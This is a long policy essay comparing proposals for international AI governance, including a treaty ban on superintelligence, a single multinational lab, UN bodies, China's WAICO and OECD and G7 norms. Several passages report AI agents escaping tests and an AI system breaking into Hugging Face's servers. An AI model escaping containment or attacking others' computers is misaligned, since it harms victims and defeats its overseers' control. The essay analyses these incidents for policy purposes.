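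Enforcement would begin with sanctions and appeals to the Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a forbidden project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by force, even in a state that never joined. This would avoid a veto in the Council, but it would also let a state act on its own reading of disputed evidence, possibly against a rival with nuclear weapons. Proponents answer that unchecked superintelligence would be worse than the risk of such a confrontation. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would threaten human survival has little reason to accept that risk. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would work technically if states adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

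### One laboratory for the world

A ban doesn't settle who, if anyone, may eventually build advanced AI. One answer is a laboratory that many states own together. Its supporters often cite CERN, where governments share the cost of equipment that none could easily pay for alone. But CERN has no monopoly, and it publishes its results.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a highly secure institution, almost the opposite of CERN in its openness. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks.

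The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, another treaty proposal, gives a joint laboratory a smaller role in a system with four risk tiers. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need licences based on common standards. Only the joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI. States would prohibit the most dangerous AI until adequate safety measures existed. A separate agency would set standards and monitor how states applied them.

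A monopoly would simplify inspection. Under MAGIC, any large training run outside the consortium would break the rules, so inspectors would only have to check whether a run belonged to the consortium, rather than judge whether it was safe, as they must under a licensing system. A monopoly would also remove the race between companies, as long as the moratorium held.

But the arrangement would put a great deal of power in one place, and Bengio named the concentration of power in his speech as one of three global threats. States would have to agree who directs the laboratory, who can copy its models and what happens to a member that leaves. Mistakes inside the laboratory could also be harder to catch without competitors to notice them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis leave aside whether states could be persuaded to adopt the moratorium on which their "positive vision" depends.

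### How well the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison is strongest for hardware. Frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. A few companies design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Uranium, by contrast, comes from mines in more than a dozen countries. With the cooperation of a few states, an agency could track new chips from the factory, but it would have to search for chips already sold.

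Nuclear safeguards also have a stable physical measure, which AI lacks. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity because of how bombs work, and better software will not greatly reduce that amount. A compute threshold is a guess about which models might be dangerous, and it goes out of date as methods improve. An agency could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection. OpenAI's alternative, a capability threshold, would track the danger better, but nobody can fully measure a model's abilities until after training it.

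International inspectors already work with civilian technology and private companies, although critics often object that AI is mostly civilian and that private companies lead it. Nuclear reactors have civilian uses, and inspectors from the OPCW, Üzümcü's former organisation, have routinely visited private chemical plants for decades. These plants make ordinary products but handle substances with military uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has rules to protect the companies' secrets. Access to model weights is a more serious problem, because a dishonest inspector might steal a model worth billions.

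The most awkward difference from the nuclear system is that an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, because they lead the field. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both among five states with nuclear weapons, and lets those five keep most of their nuclear activities outside mandatory inspection. Both countries can also veto any penalty in the Security Council. A-Baki acknowledged the Council's paralysis as a problem but hoped its members would cooperate for everyone's benefit. Smaller states can obstruct inspection even in the nuclear system. When OpenAI made its proposal in 2023, Quartz recalled that North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Bengio replies that the AI race threatens every nation, including the leaders. That gives the leaders a reason to want limits on each other, but it does not show that either would open its own laboratories first.

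The speed of AI development is another difficulty. Bayer (2025), a Hungarian scholar, considers the comparison with the IAEA only partly valid because AI development is decentralised and fast-moving. The Elders, in a statement that Robinson and Bengio signed, reject the claim that AI moves too fast to regulate. Both are partly right, because some stages of AI development are faster than others. A company needs many months to build a large data centre and often weeks or months to train a frontier model, which gives inspectors time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted only days, and monthly inspections would have missed it. A licence could still have required OpenAI to keep its monitoring switched on and to report the first escape in May, although staff could have reported the escape only if they recognised it.

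## The case for building on the United Nations

A new inspectorate would need a treaty, a budget and staff before it could inspect any data centres. The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where most of the world's governments discuss it. Neither can give orders to developers, but supporters of working through the UN would rather have states build on them than create a new body.

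### The panel and the Dialogue

The General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot join, but company employees can if they disclose their conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. The appointments were more contentious than the panel's design. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the first 40 members, from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two. Their terms began in February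 2026.

The panel assesses existing research. Each year it writes one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add briefs on single topics. It may therefore tell governments how often a safeguard fails, but not that they should require a better one. The resolution doesn't let the panel demand records from a company, so what it can say about an accident depends largely on what the developer and the victim disclose.

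The panel has worked quickly so far, finishing a preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and publishing it on 1 July 2026. Under the resolution, it does not have to wait for governments to approve its text line by line, as the IPCC must. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarises a press release in which the panel described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to act. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) gives the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity would grow roughly three to eight times between annual reports, which suggests that it will be hard for an annual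 report to provide evidence in time.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN conference. Governments attend with companies, researchers and campaigners. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary afterwards.

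Both bodies cover only civilian AI, although the same model can find security flaws for a company or an army. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to staff them from existing resources, and invited states, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions. AI developers could therefore help pay for the panel that assesses their products, though the contributions must be public. Neither body is permanent, and the Assembly may decide during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue them.

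### What the first Dialogue produced

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said 111 of the countries had never joined any discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Delegations at the Dialogue had little common ground. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Delegations also said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. The recurring theme was universal access to AI and the ability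 to govern it, and the post argues that this is the area where the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

Access to AI and safety will probably have to be part of the same bargain. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, said in an interview before the meeting that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026). A government with that fear has little reason to work on restraining frontier models unless it gets something in return.

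OpenAI's agents escaped again a day after the Dialogue closed, so the risk was no longer hypothetical when governments next met at the UN in September.

### Three appeals in one week

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

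Norway and Finland had the most specific text. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They should also make scientific expertise and trustworthy evaluations available to countries in every region.
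3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed.

The text is softer than some coverage suggests. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described it as a call for binding oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in it. The signatories do want to make testing before deployment mandatory, but this would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The most original idea is to convene states when a model reaches a certain level of ability. An institution could do that without its own inspectors, but somebody would have to measure the models and alert it.

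On 21 September the list of signatories had 22 names, from 20 states and the European Commission. The states included Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, were absent, as were Britain and France. By 20 November the list covered 32 states and the Commission.

Two days after the call appeared, the heads of three AI companies addressed the Security Council at the meeting where Bengio proposed licensing. Judging by Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), none of them went as far as he did. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted a rapid system for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts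 could warn each other. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that he wanted the standards to let countries compare evidence and verify compliance without entrenching the leading companies. Neither account mentions him repeating his 2023 proposal for an agency with inspectors.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways of evaluating frontier models and verifying each other's commitments, along with common tests for misuse and loss of control and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, proposed requiring developers to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what their agents did.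 Of these proposals, sharing traces would help defenders most, but it would also require developers to give up the most secrecy.

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that companies could not prevent disaster alone. He promised to seek a single set of global standards, but through the G20, which Britain leads in 2027. It also reports that the United States opposed any new global structure.

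On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The safeguards he meant were testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake had made it too late to call for a halt. According to Garekar, he added that the world might need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA as examples. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework in his speech.

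### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres made a proposal of his own on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with six elements, which allAfrica lists:

- safety measures that all states share
- a common approach to testing
- clear standards and safeguards
- a minimum of transparency
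- evaluation and oversight of advanced models by independent parties
- help for every country in applying all of this

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them.

Gill had told reporters three days earlier that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", although the list resembles the outline of a treaty. He said countries could use the framework to build up their own safety infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with independent oversight of advanced models. If oversight remains national, most countries can examine only the models that reach them, and the states where developers train those models can ignore the framework.

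The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The summit issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his deadline will fall in the first year of his successor, who may have other priorities.

### How a framework convention grows

Singapore's suggestion could lead to firmer obligations, because a framework convention is a treaty from the start. The states that join it meet regularly as a conference of the parties, which negotiates later protocols. Each state decides whether to join each protocol, so reluctant governments can take part in the talks before they accept any limits.

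The method worked best for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required states to do little more than cooperate on research and exchange information. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In September 1987 states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) within about a decade. It took effect in January 1989.

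Parties to the protocol can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the new limits bind every party without fresh ratification. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them. Parties also restricted trade in the chemicals with states that had not joined, which made staying outside expensive. Every UN member has since joined, and the parties have phased out CFCs almost completely.

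Climate negotiators used the same form with much less success. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol set limits only for industrial countries and did not take effect until 2005. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Because the parties to the convention have never agreed on voting rules, they decide by consensus, which gives a few determined governments great power to delay. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each state chooses its own target, and global emissions are far higher than in 1992.

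The ozone and climate treaties had nearly identical legal forms, so something else explains their different results. A small number of companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas whole economies ran on fossil fuels. Frontier AI also has few producers, which is encouraging. But a government that gives up a more capable model has no substitute for it, and rival states see AI, unlike refrigerants, as a source of power.

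An AI convention would therefore do better to begin with protocols that do not require anyone to give up a product. Incident reporting is the obvious candidate, followed by common tests. If states later agreed on a compute threshold, they could copy the ozone treaty's rule and allow a two-thirds vote to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. That would partly solve the problem of thresholds going out of date, but the leading AI states would have to accept that others could outvote them.

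### Legitimacy and the interests of small states

Guterres argued in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. But he also said that power was moving from states to a few companies and individuals, and that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not equipped for this. Altman agreed on the need for broader representation, telling the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

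Legitimacy is partly a practical matter, because the states that lead in AI know what their own companies and hospitals need but have less reason to look for failures elsewhere. According to a panel brief cited by allAfrica, models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, which a safety test in English would not reveal. Emergency response is also uneven. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, so an AI agent that attacked a bank in a poor country might meet almost no organised defence.

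Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no chance to share their perspective on the rules that affect them. When asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said it should, and that this should be a condition of sale. Barbados is too small a customer to insist on that alone, but companies would find it harder to refuse a hundred governments asking for the same clause in their contracts. The UN is a natural place to draft that clause.

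But such a switch would protect only Barbadian customers, by stopping them from using a model. An agent running on servers abroad could still attack Barbadian computers. An equal vote in the General Assembly gives a small state no control over those servers, and the governments that do control them have not agreed to share that control. President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested pressuring the companies instead, by making market access depend on their agreement to a declaration he had sponsored.

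### Vagueness, fear and delay

The autumn's appeals often use tentative verbs such as "explore" and "begin". Defenders of the UN route can answer that resolution 79/325 passed without a vote because it required so little, and that the Vienna Convention was vague too. The ozone negotiators, however, left Vienna planning to negotiate a protocol on one group of chemicals, by 1987 if possible. Guterres has given a date for AI, but no government has yet said which duty should come first.

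Two members of the panel also criticized how people talk about AI risk. On 21 September a reporter asked the panel about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Barral's employer has an interest in calming fears about AI, but Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, also complained that people treated AI risk as either the end of the world or insignificant. At the Security Council, Delangue objected to science-fiction imagery, while France's foreign minister compared AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

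Bengio replied by separating what scientists know about the risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. He called for a rational discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity. Two days later he told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A danger can be imminent while its size remains uncertain, so the statements are compatible, but the second was bound to make the headlines. The criticism weakens the case for a ban on superintelligence more than the case for most of what the UN is discussing. Shared tests and incident reports would be worth having even if AI never threatened human survival, because agents have already broken into other people's computers.

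The objection about delay is harder to answer. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about ten weeks after the attack, but treaties take much longer. The ozone negotiators were fast by diplomatic standards, and they still needed almost four years to get from the convention to limits in force. If states adopted an AI convention at the end of 2027, the same pace would bring its first binding limits into force in the autumn of 2031.

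States can save some of that time by using a mandate they have already agreed to. The next Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and resolution 79/325 requires its co-chairs to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first decided to create the panel and the Dialogue. That review's session opens two months before Guterres's deadline. Governments could bring a draft duty to report incidents and begin applying it voluntarily while lawyers work on a treaty.

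## China's case for a new organisation open to all states

In July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed a treaty to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), two months before Norway and Finland asked states to explore a new institution. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and any state can apply to join. Members would get help with AI technology and training without having to accept inspectors or limits on their own projects.

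### Development and safety together

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology two years later (China, 2025). In the initiative, China asks states to give equal weight to development and security (安全, which also means safety). It wants every country to help govern AI because the technology brings great opportunities and hard-to-predict risks that affect all of humanity.

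It makes practical sense to treat development and safety together, because a country with few engineers and little computing power cannot test the models it imports or trace an attack on its hospitals. Training and equipment would make it safer as well as richer. A treaty that only restrained AI would also preserve the lead of the countries that already have it.

Sovereignty is another large part of the initiative, which holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and that foreign suppliers should obey local law. China also objects to exclusive groups and technological monopolies that keep others from developing AI. It has an obvious interest in this, because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. But the complaint about exclusion also applies to other countries, since most of those at the UN's first Dialogue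 were new to such talks.

At that Dialogue, Chinese delegates presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, while the United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. A government can run an open model on its own machines, so a foreign company cannot later cut off its access.

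In the safety programme of its 2023 initiative, China also asked for testing based on levels of risk and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, but it founded WAICO, an international institution for AI, outside the UN.

### From the initiative to the treaty

China first promised in its 2017 plan to take part in governing AI internationally, but its proposal for a separate organisation came much later. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) still called for global cooperation in general terms. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan for an organisation on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said the new body would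 begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

In June 2026, China presented the plan as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide (CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on establishing the organisation in Shanghai on 16 July, with Guterres present (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

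SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, gives the most complete list of members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It lists 13 original signatories in Asia (including Russia), ten in Africa, four in Latin America and two in Europe (Belarus and Serbia). Eight more states joined soon afterwards, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. By 9 November China's foreign ministry gave the number of founding members as 38, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. SESEC's list does not include the United States, Japan, India, Britain or any member of the EU.

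SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the world's population is closer to two-fifths by ordinary population figures, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

### What the agreement provides

Magliveras, the law professor who counted signatures for the Council of Europe's convention, has published an analysis of the WAICO agreement. The main provisions, with some details from SESEC, are these:

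| Article | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | Make human-centred AI available to all, widen cooperation on fair terms, narrow the AI divide, address risks together |
| 3 | Scope and functions | Civilian AI only, with six functions |
| 5 and 6 | Organs | A Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out; the Council can set up subsidiary bodies |
| 7 | Decisions | Quorum of two-thirds of the members; consensus or, if that fails, two-thirds of members present and voting |
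| 9 | Finance | Annual contributions from members, outside contributions, income from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to all states, but the Council approves applications |
| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | Written notice of at least one year |

Article 3 would give the organisation six functions. It would match supply with demand, for example by introducing a health ministry that needs a diagnostic system to a developer that makes one. It would help members build their skills and infrastructure. It would coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and share good practice. Members would also cooperate on research and on an "open-source ecosystem". The last two functions are to promote global governance that converges with the UN process and to work with other international organisations.

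Besides collecting members' dues, WAICO can accept contributions from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. It can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services. Project revenue could give WAICO a steady income, but it could also tempt the organisation to favour the companies that pay for its projects when it helps governments choose AI systems.

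Members' contributions will follow the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider a member's ability to pay. A state that withdraws must still pay what it owes.

### Votes and ratifications

Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would carry a decision if all 29 original signatories became members, and that a single vote could be enough with three members. Both figures are one too low if everyone present votes. With 29 members, a quorum is 20 (two-thirds of 29, rounded up), and a decision needs 14 votes (two-thirds of 20, rounded up). With three members, a quorum is two, and both must agree because one vote is only half.

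His figures are possible if a member abstains. The Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, as reproduced by the UN Environment Programme, defines parties "present and voting" as those that cast a yes or no vote. If WAICO adopts the same definition, a member that abstains will count towards the quorum but not towards the total used to calculate the two-thirds majority. With 20 members present and one abstaining, 13 votes out of 19 would then carry a decision. With two present and one abstaining, one vote would be enough. Further abstentions could also lower the number of votes needed in a larger Council, unless its rules of procedure set a minimum.

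These low numbers matter mainly at the start. The Council still has to adopt its financial regulations and a scale of contributions, and it will presumably write its own rules of procedure. If only three states belonged then, any two could outvote the third once attempts at consensus failed. Later members would inherit the rules, though they could vote to change them. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and a decision would need 18 votes if all 26 voted.

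In early December 2026 the agreement had at most two known approvals and needed at least one more. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Russia's government published its decision to accept the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the news agency Sputnik. Acceptance has the same effect as ratification in treaty law, but it usually counts only once the other side has received formal notice.

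### What WAICO lacks for safety supervision

On the day of the signing, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI system of unknown origin had broken into its servers. The new organisation would have had no clear role in such a case even if it had already been running. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC lists model testing or developer inspections among the organisation's functions, and neither lists a duty to report accidents. The United States, where OpenAI is based, has also not joined, so a reporting duty would not have applied there.

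Of the jobs proposed for an international AI body, WAICO would mostly take on spreading AI's benefits and, to a lesser extent, coordinating standards. Members promise to address AI's risks collectively, but the reported text does not specify how. None of the six functions covers the risk-based testing that China called for in 2023. The foreign ministry's plans in November were for practical cooperation and training for the Global South, not testing (Yicai).

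The Council could fill part of this gap without a new treaty. It can set up working groups, and one could design common tests or collect incident reports from willing members. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce legally binding principles. That may be optimistic, because the reported functions are to "align", "coordinate" and "promote", which do not clearly include imposing duties on members or companies.

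A modest safety programme could still be useful, because the most capable developers in WAICO's member states are in China. If WAICO asked developers to report serious accidents, the request would apply first to companies in China, its founder. Outsiders would learn from their reports how often Chinese AI agents escape from tests, which the American disclosures of 2026 could not show. China could volunteer this information, and people who see WAICO as a sales channel would then have reason to reconsider.

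The lack of testing is more serious because the organisation would also help spread open-source models, which gives it a particular reason to test them before release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards against misuse. A poor state gains independence from foreign suppliers, but others at home or abroad can use the same model against it. Open publication lets independent researchers examine a model, but only after its release.

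### The criticism that WAICO serves Chinese influence

China proposed WAICO, wrote the invitations and will host the headquarters. Magliveras calls it a project that one state has devised and so far carried out. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will have real pluralism or end up using Chinese-led standards. SESEC's sponsors compete with China over technical standards, so they have their own reasons to worry, but the concern has some basis because most members have limited technology of their own.

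The voting rules partly answer this concern. If each member has one vote, as the reported rules imply, China would need at least 13 allies to win a vote of 20 members, and no reported provision gives it a veto. The Council must also consider geographical balance when it elects its chair. But China could also gain influence outside the votes. A ministry that builds its tax system on a Chinese model will find it easier to adopt standards that fit the model, and the matching service could lead many ministries to the same suppliers. Who runs the Secretariat, who pays for it and whose products it recommends will probably matter more than the formal rules.

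China can gain influence while giving poorer members real help. The Shanghai conference has already produced 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in AI. Whatever China's motives, a government with no comparable offer from elsewhere may reasonably accept some Chinese influence in return for trained engineers.

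According to Magliveras, A. Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a May 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that China will also use WAICO's work to shape UN discussions. The votes of 38 states would not be enough, since they make up only a fifth of the General Assembly. A finished set of guidelines might achieve more, because delegations that lack AI experts often find it easier to amend someone else's draft than to write one. Other governments therefore have a reason to produce good drafts of their own.

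### Whether WAICO splits AI governance

In a November 2026 commentary, the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily complained that AI governance was badly fragmented and gave developing countries too small a voice. Another organisation without the United States or the EU could give those countries more say but also fragment governance further.

China's supporters can point to Article 3, which commits WAICO to convergence with the UN process, and to Guterres. In Shanghai he called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). He welcomed WAICO but did not endorse it as the main forum, and four months later, in Bridgetown, he argued that the UN should lead. Magliveras, who considers the UN "in tatters", thinks its weakness encourages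 newcomers to usurp its role. He wrote in August that nobody was discussing a UN treaty on AI, but Singapore suggested one in September.

So far, states have not divided into two camps. Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership in Shanghai, but only weeks earlier the country had joined an American-hosted scheme in Washington, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Governments that need technology have good reason to join every scheme open to them.

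Western states could also take part. The Council can admit any non-member state as an observer, which would let a government follow the work without paying dues. Magliveras expects the EU to stay away because it already has the AI Act. EU members' distrust of China and Russia is a more likely obstacle, since the Act has not stopped them from working on AI in the OECD.

A split would become much more likely if WAICO issued technical standards that conflicted with those used elsewhere. Kenya might then have to run two sets of tests on the same model, one for its partners in Shanghai and another for the governments that signed the frontier call.

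## The case for shared norms and tests without a new authority

Kenya already shares some tests with other governments. It belongs to a network of ten government bodies that examine AI models together without a treaty or any power over developers. Supporters of this approach think governments can agree on principles, tests and reports now, even if they never create an agency.

The best argument for shared norms and tests without a new authority is speed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes completed its first joint test in November 2024, the month it launched, whereas even the ozone treaties took years to produce binding limits. Engineers can also rewrite a test as soon as a new model makes it useless, without waiting for parliaments to ratify the change. Companies can sign a declaration alongside governments, which helps because companies know the most about frontier models.

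### Principles for governments and companies

The best-known norms come from the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 group of rich democracies. None is legally binding.

| Text | Who adopted it | What it asks for | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | 47 adherents by 2024, including the United States and the EU | Respect for human rights, transparency, safety and accountability; since 2024, ways to override, repair or retire systems that misbehave | The OECD collects national AI policies |
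| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | All 193 members at the time | No social scoring or mass surveillance; as a rule, no life-and-death decisions by AI; ethical impact assessments | Governments report on their progress |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments, for companies that develop advanced AI | Tests before and after release, public reports on capabilities and limits, protection of model weights, exchange of information on incidents | Companies answer a public questionnaire |

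The OECD's work has influenced binding law. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system in nearly the OECD's words, and in 2019 the G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. It is harder to tell whether the principles have changed anyone's conduct, because a duty to make AI "robust" is too general for anyone to prove a breach.

UNESCO's provision on mass surveillance is specific enough to tell when a country is violating it. China adopted it and still runs one of the world's largest facial-recognition networks. The United States was not a UNESCO member when the provision was adopted in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO has had more success with a questionnaire that dozens of governments have used to find gaps in their own AI laws and institutions.

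The G7 code has the best follow-up. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework in which companies describe how they look for risks, secure their models and handle incidents. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took part in the first round. Outsiders can compare the answers, but the OECD does not audit them. A truthful answer can still leave out the case that matters, such as OpenAI's hacking test without the usual safeguards.

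### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They set no rules, but Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, several companies agreed to let governments test models before release, and participants backed a scientific report on the risks.

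The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific promises of the summit series. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, and four more joined later. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

The companies have kept these promises unevenly. Elon Musk's xAI issued a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no safety documentation for about three weeks, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments. No one has the authority to settle such a dispute, since each company writes its own framework and judges its own compliance.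 Still, the pledge probably persuaded several companies to write a framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before Seoul, and by the end of 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had.

France called the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and the environment. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign. DW (2025) reports that US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. A British government spokesperson, quoted in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach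 to AI*, made the opposite complaint, that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

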